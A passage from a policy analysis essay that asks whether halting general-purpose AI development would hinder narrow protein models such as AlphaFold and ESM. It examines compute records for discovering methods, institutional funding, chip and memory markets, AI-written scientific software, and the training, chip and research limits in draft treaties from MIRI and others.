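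The large-scale figures are extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so small errors in α or β would change these figures greatly. Researchers have also put much more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, although training data made a large difference to the ESM protein models.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separate compute-independent advances, which help at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large models. They tested several methods on language models of two sizes. In their results, a gain below 1 means that the method made training less efficient:

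| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| **Classed as compute-independent** | | |
| Layer normalisation (rescales the numbers inside each layer) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster way of computing attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| **Classed as compute-dependent** | | |
| Multi-query attention (heads share keys and values) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
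| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The methods classed as compute-dependent improved with model size, but even at the larger size they gave about no net benefit. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost much of their advantage, and the combined gain fell by almost half. The experiment used two small models and shortened training runs, so it gives little idea of what would happen at the scale of AlphaFold.

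Sanderson and colleagues class the transformer as compute-dependent, meaning that it becomes more valuable with scale, but its advantage was already obvious in small experiments in 2017. The smaller version, trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, translated English into German better than any earlier system. The best earlier system was a group of networks trained with 23 times as much compute.

Residual connections behaved in a similar way. He and colleagues trained image networks with and without them:

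| Network | Error without residual connections | Error with them |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Residual connections made almost no difference in the shallower network, so testing only that network would have given researchers no reason to use them. Their benefit appeared in the deeper network, which took only about 3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, estimated by the same method as above.

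### What this means for narrow models

AlphaFold 3 and the largest ESM-2 used more compute than the 2023 level in the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, and AlphaFold 2 used about a sixth of that level. If the results for language carry over to proteins, these models are large enough to get most of the benefit of the transformer. The results may not carry over, because sequence data are less varied than text and a lower loss does not always lead to better biological predictions.

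For the same reason, a halt could do only limited harm to narrow models. Suppose a new method helps only models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. A halt might prevent its discovery, but a protein model trained with 10^22 FLOP would not have benefited from it. If the method does help at 10^22 FLOP, researchers can find that out with a trial about as large as the protein model's own training run. A halt would prevent that discovery only if its compute limit were below the scale at which narrow models are trained, or if nobody thought the method worth trying before it had worked in a larger system.

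Barnett's study of the compute used to discover new methods supports the same conclusion. He listed 36 methods used to train two leading open language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in each method's original paper. About half of the methods' experiments would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator from 2019. Training GPT-2 took a week on 32 TPU chips, according to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). That is roughly 10^21 FLOP. None of the 36 methods took more than 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

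ESM C uses at least two methods from Barnett's list besides the transformer. The experiments behind rotary embeddings took about 10^20 FLOP, and those behind SwiGLU took 5.6 × 10^20. The experiments behind two DeepSeek methods were among the largest on the list, at more than 10^23 FLOP for each method. One method divides a network into many small specialist parts, and the other compresses the keys and values in attention.

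The experiments behind nine of the methods used a negligible number of operations but a lot of hardware. Most of these methods spread training over many chips without changing the result, so they could be tested with a few training steps instead of a full run. The largest such test used hardware capable of about 480 quadrillion operations per second, about 60 times the capacity of AlphaFold 2's hardware. Narrow models that train on a hundred chips have little need for methods that coordinate thousands.

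### Failed trials and late recognition

Published totals leave out most of the work behind a discovery. Vaswani and colleagues credit one of their team with testing "countless model variants", but report only a few of them. Barnett estimates that all the models described in their paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, less than twice the compute used for the largest one.

A few projects on image generation kept full records. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) reports that training the final network once took 0.68 megawatt-hours of electricity, out of 132 for the whole project. For its successor, *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), the figures were 0.9 and 225 megawatt-hours. That project included more than 1,400 exploratory training runs and would have taken about 92 years on a single graphics processor. *Score-based Generative Modeling in Latent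 Space* (2021), on a method closely related to diffusion, reports a total of 350,000 processor-hours, or 40 years on one processor.

So the final run can be as little as 0.4% of a project's compute. If the same was true of the transformer, its discovery took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly three times as much as AlphaFold 2's final training run. Automated searches can use even more compute. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* describes a search for better transformer designs that ran for 979 million training steps, about 3,300 times as many as one ordinary model needed. At that ratio, finding the transformer would have taken 8 × 10^22 FLOP, at most a hundredth of what a frontier system of 2025 took.

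How much this hidden compute matters depends on what a limit applies to. A project could make a thousand small failed attempts under a cap on each training run, but not under a cap on a laboratory's total compute. Barnett considers caps of the second kind, such as 10^21 FLOP a month. The protein models also had failed trials, so counting exploration would raise the compute figures for using a method as well as for discovering it.

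Small experiments can also give wrong answers. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws and advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more training data. Gundlach and colleagues explain that this advice was mistaken, partly because the experiments were too small. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 with larger experiments, which led to the Chinchilla scaling laws, and recommended increasing model size and data equally. Barnett estimates that their study used about 10^23 FLOP, more than the training of any version of ESM-2. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction produced a 3.7-fold gain in training efficiency at 2023 compute levels and a smaller gain at smaller scales. Developers of large protein models could benefit from it too.

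Researchers may also need to see a method succeed at scale before they build a project around it. Barnett's totals leave out later studies that confirm a method in larger models, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could keep the most valuable methods from being recognised at all. DeepMind began to rebuild AlphaFold in mid-2019, two years after the transformer paper. By then BERT and GPT-2 had shown that transformers worked well beyond translation. DeepMind might not have relied so heavily on attention without those examples, but each of the two models took only about 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP to train.

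Future methods may take more compute to discover. Among the methods in Barnett's list that needed a measurable amount, compute use rose about 2.5-fold a year. If this continued, a typical discovery in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, more than almost any protein model has used. Part of the rise probably reflects how much compute researchers had rather than how much they needed, and Barnett expects them to run smaller experiments and abandon failures sooner if compute becomes scarce.

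Barnett, who works at MIRI, sees it as a weakness of compute limits that researchers can discover better methods with little compute, because those methods would eventually let people build dangerous systems with less compute. He recommends combining the limits with other measures, such as legal ones. If those measures directly restricted research on training methods, they could prevent narrow models from benefiting from new methods even where a limit on compute would not.

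## Evidence from institutions: staff, money, chips and software

Besides a new method, a narrow model needs paid researchers, chips and maintained software. Companies that build general-purpose AI have provided all of these to protein science at one time or another, but so have universities, charities, governments and drug companies. A team's history can show that a source of supply exists, but not how much it mattered, because nobody can rerun the history without it.

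### Google DeepMind and Meta

AlphaFold began at DeepMind, a company whose main goal was general AI. Google, its owner, paid the staff and supplied the chips. Hassabis put Jumper in charge of the team six months after Jumper's PhD, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. The project earned Google prestige but little direct revenue, and Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold free reportedly caused friction inside the company, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

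In mid-2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved the dedicated AlphaFold team. Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team* reports that a couple of his colleagues went there too. The Next Web reported that other members moved to Isomorphic Labs, to Google's general-purpose model Gemini, or to work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. A spokesperson told Scientific American that many of these moves had happened more than a year earlier, so the team seems to have dispersed gradually. AlphaFold's public database and prediction server remained available.

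Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's AI for Science team, told the Financial Times that the company had focused for nine years on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, but that "the strategy has evolved". The Decoder reports that the company is now also building Gemini-powered systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

Two scientists in the field were not alarmed by the breakup. Moult, who co-founded CASP, found it unsurprising because DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and then passed it. He doubts that the breakup will make AlphaFold less useful, since other groups now do the same kind of work. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group pioneered some of the methods that preceded AlphaFold, said she would have done the same because there was no reason to continue a finished job.

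Moult's point about other groups is more relevant to the dependence argument, but it applies only to work that follows a breakthrough. DeepMind had published AlphaFold's design, and by 2024 it had also released code for running AlphaFold 3 and given academics access to the trained weights. Groups that can extend a published design may still lack the staff or money to produce the next one.

According to The Decoder's *Meta abandons protein-folding AI project, focusing on commercial generative AI instead*, Meta laid off the roughly dozen researchers on its ESMFold protein team in the spring of 2023, months after releasing the model. The layoffs were part of a larger wave, and Meta reportedly saw no commercial potential in the project.

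Former members of the team founded EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million in 2024 and built ESM3. Alex Rives, its chief scientist, told Fortune (2024) that the sum reflected how much computing the models needed, which he compared to the needs of other frontier AI projects. In November 2025 the EvolutionaryScale team joined Biohub, the non-profit founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, and Rives became its head of science. Biohub (2025) announced at the same time that it would expand its computing capacity tenfold, to 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs) by 2028. It has also committed $500 million to building predictive models of human cells.

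A technology company, private investors and a charity have each funded the ESM models. Development continued after Meta lost interest, although Zuckerberg runs Meta and his fortune comes from it. That fortune came mostly from advertising on social networks, which a halt to general-purpose AI would not end.

Both companies funded protein research while it suited them and later turned towards general-purpose products. General AI laboratories give researchers skills and equipment that help protein science, but they can also hire those researchers away from it. In the same week that Jumper announced his move, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of his company's team, an amount few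 universities could offer.

### Universities, consortia and start-ups

Baker's group built RoseTTAFold at a university, using ideas from DeepMind. "We were inspired by the advances they made," Baker said in an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted under the title *Scientists at DeepMind and Meta Press Fusion of AI, Biology*.

Boltz-1, one of the open versions of AlphaFold 3, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where doctoral students Gabriele Corso and Jeremy Wohlwend and research scientist Saro Passaro led the work. They released the trained model, its code and its training data, and allowed companies to use all three.

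The MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* lists the project's supporters, none of which is a general AI laboratory. Grants came from the US National Science Foundation, a US defence programme on medical countermeasures, and a cancer research partnership financed by Cancer Research UK and the US National Cancer Institute. The US Department of Energy and the company Genesis Therapeutics provided computing, and Genesis also helped with engineering.

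The clinic describes MIT as the first academic institution to reach AlphaFold 3's accuracy. The evidence was indirect, since the team compared Boltz-1 with Chai-1, another reproduction of AlphaFold 3, and inferred from the results that Boltz-1 also matched the original.

The OpenFold consortium trained a comparable model, OpenFold3-preview 2, on a larger scale. Training took 14 days on 256 Nvidia H100 processors, or 86,016 processor-hours, according to *STORM* (2026), a paper on predicting how tightly drugs bind to proteins. If the processors reached 30% of their maximum speed, that is roughly 10^23 FLOP, about twice the estimate for AlphaFold 3. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, the run would cost about $260,000. *STORM* also makes a very rough estimate for Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, by assuming that training time grows in proportion to the number of training structures.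 Boltz-2 used 5 million structures and OpenFold3-preview 2 used 13 million, which gives about 33,000 H100 hours for Boltz-2, or $100,000 at the same price.

A large research grant could cover either sum. But each is the cost of only one training run and excludes salaries and failed experiments. DeepMind had also already tested and published the main features of the design.

Once such a model exists, scientists can adapt it on public machines. *Adapting Boltz-2 with limited experimental activity data improves early enrichment* (2026) describes work on the TSUBAME 4.0 supercomputer in Tokyo, with Japanese public funding. *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery* reports tests of Boltz-2 on Isambard-AI, a machine at the University of Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. That is about 20 times as many chips as the OpenFold3 run used, so a publicly owned computer can be large enough to train such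 a model if one project can get enough time on it.

The Boltz team nevertheless left the university. In *Science at the speed of inference*, published by a16z, one of their investors, the founders explain that scientists need products that an organisation maintains over time, not just academic code. In January 2026 they launched Boltz as a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter. It started with $28 million from investors and a partnership with the drug company Pfizer, according to TechRepublic's *Boltz Bags $28M Funding and Pfizer Partnership for Biomolecular AI Boost*.

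Boltz, which had by then moved to London, raised another $110 million in November (Tech.eu, *London-based Boltz raises $110M Series A*, 2026). It now sells access to proprietary models as well as offering open ones, and six of the world's twenty largest drug companies pay for its platform, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (2026). Chai Discovery, the company behind Chai-1, raised $400 million in July (Dotson, *Chai Discovery nabs $400M Series C as AI-designed antibodies reach Big Pharma*, 2026).

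Narrow protein models can therefore attract private money of their own, but it is unclear how much of that money depends on enthusiasm for AI in general. Investors who expect every kind of AI to improve quickly may pay more for a protein company than its customers alone would justify, and a halt could change those expectations. Drug companies have a more direct reason to pay because they use the predictions.

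### Chips and software from larger markets

Groups outside the general AI laboratories still rely on equipment that other customers paid to develop. People who play video games were the first large market for GPUs. Tampere University's *Blame AI for Your Empty Wallet* points out that these buyers put the manufacturers in the position to serve AI companies now. Google designed its TPU chips for its own services. Its researchers also developed the JAX software library, and Meta's researchers developed PyTorch, the library in which OpenFold and Boltz are written. Both companies release their libraries for free, so biologists can use years of engineering work without paying for it.

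Scientists benefit from the wider market for AI chips because most of the cost of a chip design comes before the first sale. Protein science alone would be a poor market for these chips. A design that cost $1 billion would add $1,000 to the price of each chip if a million were sold, but $100,000 if only 10,000 were sold, which is how many GPUs Biohub plans to have by 2028.

Biology models also benefit from the time of engineers who work on general deep learning. *Fold-CP* (2026) presents Nvidia software that splits a single large prediction across several chips, so that models like Boltz can handle bigger groups of molecules. Its acknowledgements list Nvidia's biology software team and the teams that maintain its general deep-learning libraries and improve training speed. Those general teams exist because Nvidia serves a market far larger than biology.

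In 2026 this larger market also made computing more expensive for scientists. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, produce up to 93% of the world's computer memory. They prioritised AI data centres, which left less memory for other buyers. Northeastern University (2026) cites market research showing that memory prices rose about 90% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet were on course to raise their annual spending on AI data centres from $217 billion in 2024 to roughly $650 billion in 2026, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

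The University of British Columbia's research computing office warned scientists in February that hardware prices had risen by more than 50% in about two months (UBC ARC, 2026). After a 50% rise, a fixed grant buys a third less hardware. The office added that deliveries that used to take two or three weeks could now take five months, long enough to endanger some research grants' deadlines.

Prices kept rising later in the year. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that manufacturers raised prices by as much as 45% months after customers had signed contracts. Financial firms paid because computing was valuable enough to them, but a laboratory can rarely ask its funder for 45% more. Servers with Nvidia's AI chips will cost at least 15% more from early 2027, according to *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026). Micron expects memory to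 get scarcer through 2028, according to *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026).

The Week's *RAMageddon is ravaging the tech industry* quotes the journal Nature as finding that the memory shortage hurts laboratories that already struggled to get powerful computers and pushes researchers towards methods that need less memory. None of these reports counts the scientific projects that researchers delayed or abandoned.

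Demand for general-purpose AI helps pay for better chips over the years, but during a shortage it leaves fewer chips for scientists. A halt that reduced this demand without capping chip production would probably make existing hardware cheaper at first, then leave manufacturers with less revenue to develop new hardware. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, says there could be excess memory capacity even without a halt if manufacturers expand too far.

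### General-purpose AI as a programmer

The most recent contribution is scientific software written by general-purpose AI systems. Unlike the histories of AlphaFold and ESM, this contribution can be studied in controlled experiments, because researchers can give different systems the same task and score the resulting programs.

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, tested Google's Empirical Research Assistance, or ERA. A scientist gives ERA a problem, some data and a formula for scoring solutions. A large language model writes a program, a computer runs and scores it, and the language model then tries to improve the code. ERA keeps every version in a branching tree, so it can return to an earlier one when the latest changes stop helping. To choose which program to rewrite next, it calculates for each one

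r + c√N/(n(1 + v))

Here r is the program's rank, from 0 for the worst so far to 1 for the best, and n is the number of programs in the tree. The visit count v is 1 plus the number of later versions that descend from the program, and N is the sum of all the visit counts. The constant c, which Aygün and colleagues set to 1, controls how much ERA explores.

Suppose there are ten programs and N is 25. The best program has r = 1 and v = 5, so it gets 1 + 5/(10 × 6), or 1.08. The second best has r = 0.89 but no descendants, so v = 1 and it gets 0.89 + 5/(10 × 2), or 1.14. ERA therefore rewrites the second-best program next.

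One test used measurements of gene activity in single cells. Laboratories introduce technical differences into such data, and biologists must remove them without erasing real differences between cells. ERA developed its programs on one data set, and Aygün and colleagues then tested them on six others, with about 1.7 million cells in total. Of 87 approaches, 40 beat every method on a public leaderboard, and the best improved on the top published method by 14%.

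That winning program combined two existing methods, neither of which is a neural network. ComBat removes overall differences between batches of data, and BBKNN links each cell to similar cells in other batches. Pairing published methods was the most productive strategy, with 29 of 55 combinations beating the leaderboard. Two other AI systems proposed 21 ideas, of which only 5 beat it.

ERA also wrote programs to forecast hospital admissions for COVID-19 in the United States. In a retrospective test on the 2024–25 season, its forecasts had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the official ensemble, which combines forecasts from dozens of expert teams. Many of the best programs combined historical averages with simple statistical models.

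In these cases, a general-purpose language model wrote narrow software that did not use the model's architecture. A scientist could keep using the finished programs without the language model, but would lose its help with the next problem.

To find out whether the tree search itself helped, Aygün and colleagues also had five language models each write 1,000 independent programs and kept the best one. They compared it with the best of only 128 programs from ERA. Higher scores are better for the cell data, and lower scores are better for forecasting flu:

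| Language model | Cells, best of 1,000 | Cells, ERA | Flu, best of 1,000 | Flu, ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.631 | 0.655 | 106.6 | 93.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.613 | 0.633 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.650 | 0.658 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.674 | 0.667 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.646 | 0.664 | 92.4 | 72.7 |

Repeated runs typically differed by about 0.01 on the cell data and about 1 point on flu, so the two smallest differences on the cell data and the smallest on flu could be due to chance. The search clearly helped in the other seven comparisons.

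The table also shows roughly how much a better language model helps. With the same search, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the flu error by 22% but improved the cell score by only about 0.01. Continued progress in general-purpose AI would therefore have helped the flu task considerably and the cell task very little. These scores come from the data that guided the search, and each is the best of three attempts, so the gains on new data could be smaller.

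Aygün and colleagues expect systems like ERA to cut the time needed to explore a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days, but they did not time human teams on the same tasks. The approach requires a score that a computer can calculate, and they distinguish improving such a score from discovering the causes behind the data. AlphaEvolve, another Google system, uses a similar loop of rewriting and scoring, but Aygün and colleagues note that it does not explore research ideas the way ERA does.

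Scientists also use general-purpose systems as ordinary programming assistants. *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* (2026) describes AI agents that write and run code for experiments and analyse the results with little human help, but it does not measure how much faster or better the research becomes. *Blitz* (2026), an example from protein science, speeds up the diffusion modules of AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 and was developed with public research money and computing time. Its developers used Claude and ChatGPT to help write the supporting scripts and parts of the main program, including its training loop, but not to come up with ideas, design the method or interpret the results. They could presumably have built the same software without the assistants, but more slowly.

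## Evidence from draft agreements: what a halt would forbid and permit

Whether a halt would cut off the supply of new methods depends on its wording. It could leave universities and coding assistants largely alone, or it could make publishing a new kind of network layer a crime. Most calls for a halt are too short for readers to tell what would be banned. MIRI, however, has drafted a treaty of fifteen articles with notes on each, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

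The treaty would bind the United States and China first, and other countries would join later. Its purpose is to prevent *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), which Scher and colleagues define as AI so far beyond human thinking that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. A new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, would apply the rules, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

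### Limits on training and chips

MIRI's draft limits the number of operations in each training run, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues set the ban at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the training compute of strong models from mid-2025 such as DeepSeek-V3, to leave a margin for better algorithms. Existing narrow models fall into all three of the resulting bands:

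| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Narrow models of this size (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight | AlphaFold 2; ESM-2 with 650 million parameters |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers submit all code and data, use only approved techniques, and wait for written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | AlphaFold 3; OpenFold3-preview 2; the largest ESM-2 |
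| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Evo 2; the largest ESM3 is about on the line |

Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained only on DNA, using 9 trillion letters. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would have covered it.

The limits apply to protein models as well as chatbots because the draft's definition of AI covers almost any program that learns from experience. Scher and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad. Their draft lets the Coalition Technical Body grant exceptions for safe uses, such as medical technology. An exception could permit training above 10^24 FLOP, or make approval the default in the middle band. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft mentions specialised runs "for narrow safety or medical purposes". But the body doesn't have to grant any exceptions, so a developer of protein models could not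 rely on getting one.

The draft's definition of a training run includes large searches that train many versions of a model to find the best settings. If inspectors added up the compute for all the versions, five full-size trials of AlphaFold 2 would reach 10^22 FLOP. The draft also caps further training of any model that predates the treaty at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the allowance for a new model. This cap would apply to a group improving an existing protein model, though it is still more compute than AlphaFold 3's entire training run used.

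Chips come under separate rules. Anyone could keep a cluster with the computing power of up to 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Scher and colleagues chose this size partly because such a cluster would take 7.3 days to reach the threshold for approval:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 630,720 ≈ 10^22 FLOP

Here 1.98 × 10^15 is the maximum number of low-precision operations an H100 can perform per second, 0.5 is the utilisation, and 630,720 is the number of seconds in 7.3 days. At this rate, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take two years. MIRI describes 16 H100s as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. The hardware that trained AlphaFold 2 had roughly the computing power of eight H100s.

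Clusters above the limit would have to be at declared sites, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Every supercomputer is above the limit, so a biologist's work on Isambard-AI would be monitored, even a small training run that needed no approval.

Existing AI services could continue if inspectors could verify that the chips ran only permitted models. Scientists could still ask today's chatbots to write code, and systems like ERA could use today's language models. But the limit on further training would leave little room to improve those models.

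### Article VIII and its notes

Scher and colleagues restrict research as well as compute because better algorithms would gradually make a fixed compute limit ineffective. They assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developers would no longer need approval. In a December 2025 post, MIRI raises the possibility that the compute needed falls 60-fold a year, in which case the same hundredfold drop would take just over a year.

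Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI systems, if they would significantly raise abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed
- methods for training across scattered sites that would let developers avoid monitoring or the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

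The last two would affect biologists directly, since protein models run on the same chips as chatbots. Chip factories could keep producing existing designs under monitoring, but the United States and China could jointly cap their yearly output.

The same article permits and encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, provided it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". This appears to protect most work on narrow scientific models.

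In the notes to the article, Scher and colleagues extend the ban much further, to "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", even if the saving is not dramatic or the system is not general-purpose. Read literally, the notes would ban research such as Pairmixer, which cut the training time of a protein structure predictor by 34% by removing attention. The article would permit that research, because the change does not help chatbots.

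Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues say they hope the restriction will do negligible damage outside AI, even if it has to be "somewhat broad within AI". They kept this wording in the 2026 conference version. That distinction doesn't resolve the conflict, because designing protein models is part of both biology and AI.

The narrower reading is more plausible because the article is the binding text, and the notes explain how to stop general abilities from advancing. A faster protein model would not advance those abilities. A laboratory still could not rely on that reading indefinitely, because the Coalition Technical Body could redraw the boundary of restricted research. In an emergency, its director could do so immediately, for up to thirty days.

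Even the narrower reading would forbid some research with a specific purpose. The notes cite the transformer as an example of how one invention can rapidly advance AI. Its inventors were working on translation, a specific application, but their method turned out to advance general abilities. The exemption therefore depends on what a method can do, regardless of what its inventors intended. Regulators applying it in advance would probably have allowed AlphaFold 2's triangle updates, which depend on geometry, and might have allowed diffusion while it only produced small images. The transformer and residual connections would have been harder to judge, because their wider value became clear only after other researchers had used them.

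### A new attention layer for proteins

Suppose a university laboratory invents an attention layer that halves the time needed to train a structure predictor. It could test the layer on its own 16 processors without telling anyone, as long as each training run stayed below 10^22 FLOP. According to the compute records, many important methods needed no more compute than that.

Article VIII has no minimum size, however, so the research could be illegal even if the training run was not. If the layer works only because amino acids have positions in space, it has no obvious use in a language model, and the exemption should apply. If it makes attention more efficient for any long sequence, it could help developers train chatbots with far less compute, and the laboratory might have done restricted research by accident.

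The laboratory could ask the treaty's Research Controls division for a ruling. The most direct way to test how the layer affects a language model would be to add it to one and measure the difference. But that experiment would itself be research on training general-purpose systems, so the laboratory might not be allowed to run it.

The division would class restricted research as either Controlled or Banned. If the layer were Controlled, the laboratory could continue under monitoring and would have to make its work available for review. If it were Banned, nobody could fund, host, teach or publish the work. Article VIII makes no exception that would let other biologists share a banned layer for protein research. Article IX requires each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries.

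If the division ruled the layer exempt, the laboratory could publish it and use it in small models, but could not yet use it in a model the size of AlphaFold 3. Under Article IV, training above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the Coalition Technical Body. A new layer would not be on the whitelist, and the exemption in Article VIII does not extend to it. The laboratory would have to ask the body to add the layer, and either the United States or China could veto the addition.

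The request could be hard to grant, since the draft does not mention approving a technique for only one field. A layer on the whitelist might also be available to developers of language models. Scher and colleagues also plan for inspectors to treat novel methods in these training runs as "evidence that restricted research had taken place", so a laboratory that had done only exempt research could come under suspicion for using a new method. An exception for medical technology might speed up approval, but the draft does not make clear whether it would also lift the whitelist requirement.

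Scher (2026) has since proposed a looser version of the training review in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which lists 28 ways to monitor compliance with research limits but leaves open which research to ban. Inspectors would pass any method that was "previously known or irrelevant to frontier AI". A new layer that helped only with proteins would then be acceptable. This small change in wording would remove much of the conflict between the whitelist and the exemption.

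Some of Scher's other measures could still slow down legitimate work. Organisations with the skills to do restricted research would register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publishing them. An AI system would search their code for violations. One of his example findings is "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". By that standard, a new way to train protein models would also be a violation.

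Scher names OpenAI and Anthropic as organisations that would need this monitoring, and Google DeepMind fits the same description. The next AlphaFold would face much closer scrutiny at Google DeepMind than at a university biology department. Inspectors might also monitor what people ask AI models to do, so a biologist who asked a chatbot to design a new neural network layer could trigger an alert. Scher suggests automating the reviews to make them faster than those for clinical trials. He also warns that badly implemented restrictions could harm unrestricted research.

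### Systems, compute, research or chips

Other proposals set different limits. The shortest is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A protein model falls far short of that definition, and the statement does not limit methods, compute or chips. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Governments would still have to decide how to enforce the prohibition, and a treaty like MIRI's is one option.

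Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, about 25,000 times the estimated training compute of AlphaFold 3, and cap the speed at which a finished system runs at 10^20 operations per second. Below the caps, the rules would depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. He gives AlphaFold as an example of a system strong in intelligence but not in generality. A system strong in only one of the three would face no requirements before training, though regulators might ask for evidence of safety before its release. Developers of narrow systems could also avoid the strict liability he wants for the most dangerous AI. But he would put an expert virology model in a stricter class even if it were narrow, because of what people could do with it.

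Aguirre counts compute differently than MIRI does. His total includes the training of any model that supplied training data, so ESMFold's total would include AlphaFold 2's. It excludes trial versions that developers train and then discard on their own judgement. Neither rule would affect whether any protein model trained so far falls under his proposed cap.

None of his four main measures restricts research on methods, so the laboratory with the new attention layer could publish it and use it in a model of any realistic size. The weakness is that his cap would need to fall as algorithms improved. He cites a study that found the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If regulators lowered the cap at that rate, it would reach AlphaFold 3's level in about 11 years.

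In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how a cap on training compute might end. He points out that the cap would not pause AI progress, because algorithms and training data would keep improving. He recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap. Researchers could keep developing methods during this period, provided their experiments stayed under the cap.

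In *Why a research ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for making it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms, and give the 2017 transformer paper as the reason. They predict that a ban would deter about 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. Unlike MIRI's draft, this short text includes no exemption for scientific applications. Taken literally, their proposal would stop the laboratory from publishing its layer whether or not the layer helped chatbots.

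Another option is to let one international organisation do all advanced AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares this to the plans made after the Second World War for international control of atomic energy. General-purpose methods could still improve under such a monopoly, but protein researchers would benefit only if the organisation released those methods.

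The proposals that specify their limits in most detail compare as follows:

| Proposal | Systems | Training compute | Methods research | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Ban on superintelligence | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Aguirre | Rules based on autonomy, generality and intelligence | Cap of 10^27 FLOP | No limit | Built-in controls and reporting for large clusters |
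| Finke's example | No separate limit | Cap that rises in steps | No limit | No separate limit |
| MIRI's draft | Ban on superintelligence | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | Restricted, with an exemption for applications | Monitoring of large clusters, restrictions on research into better chips |
| *Why a research ban?* | Not covered | Not covered | Ban on publishing better algorithms | Not covered |

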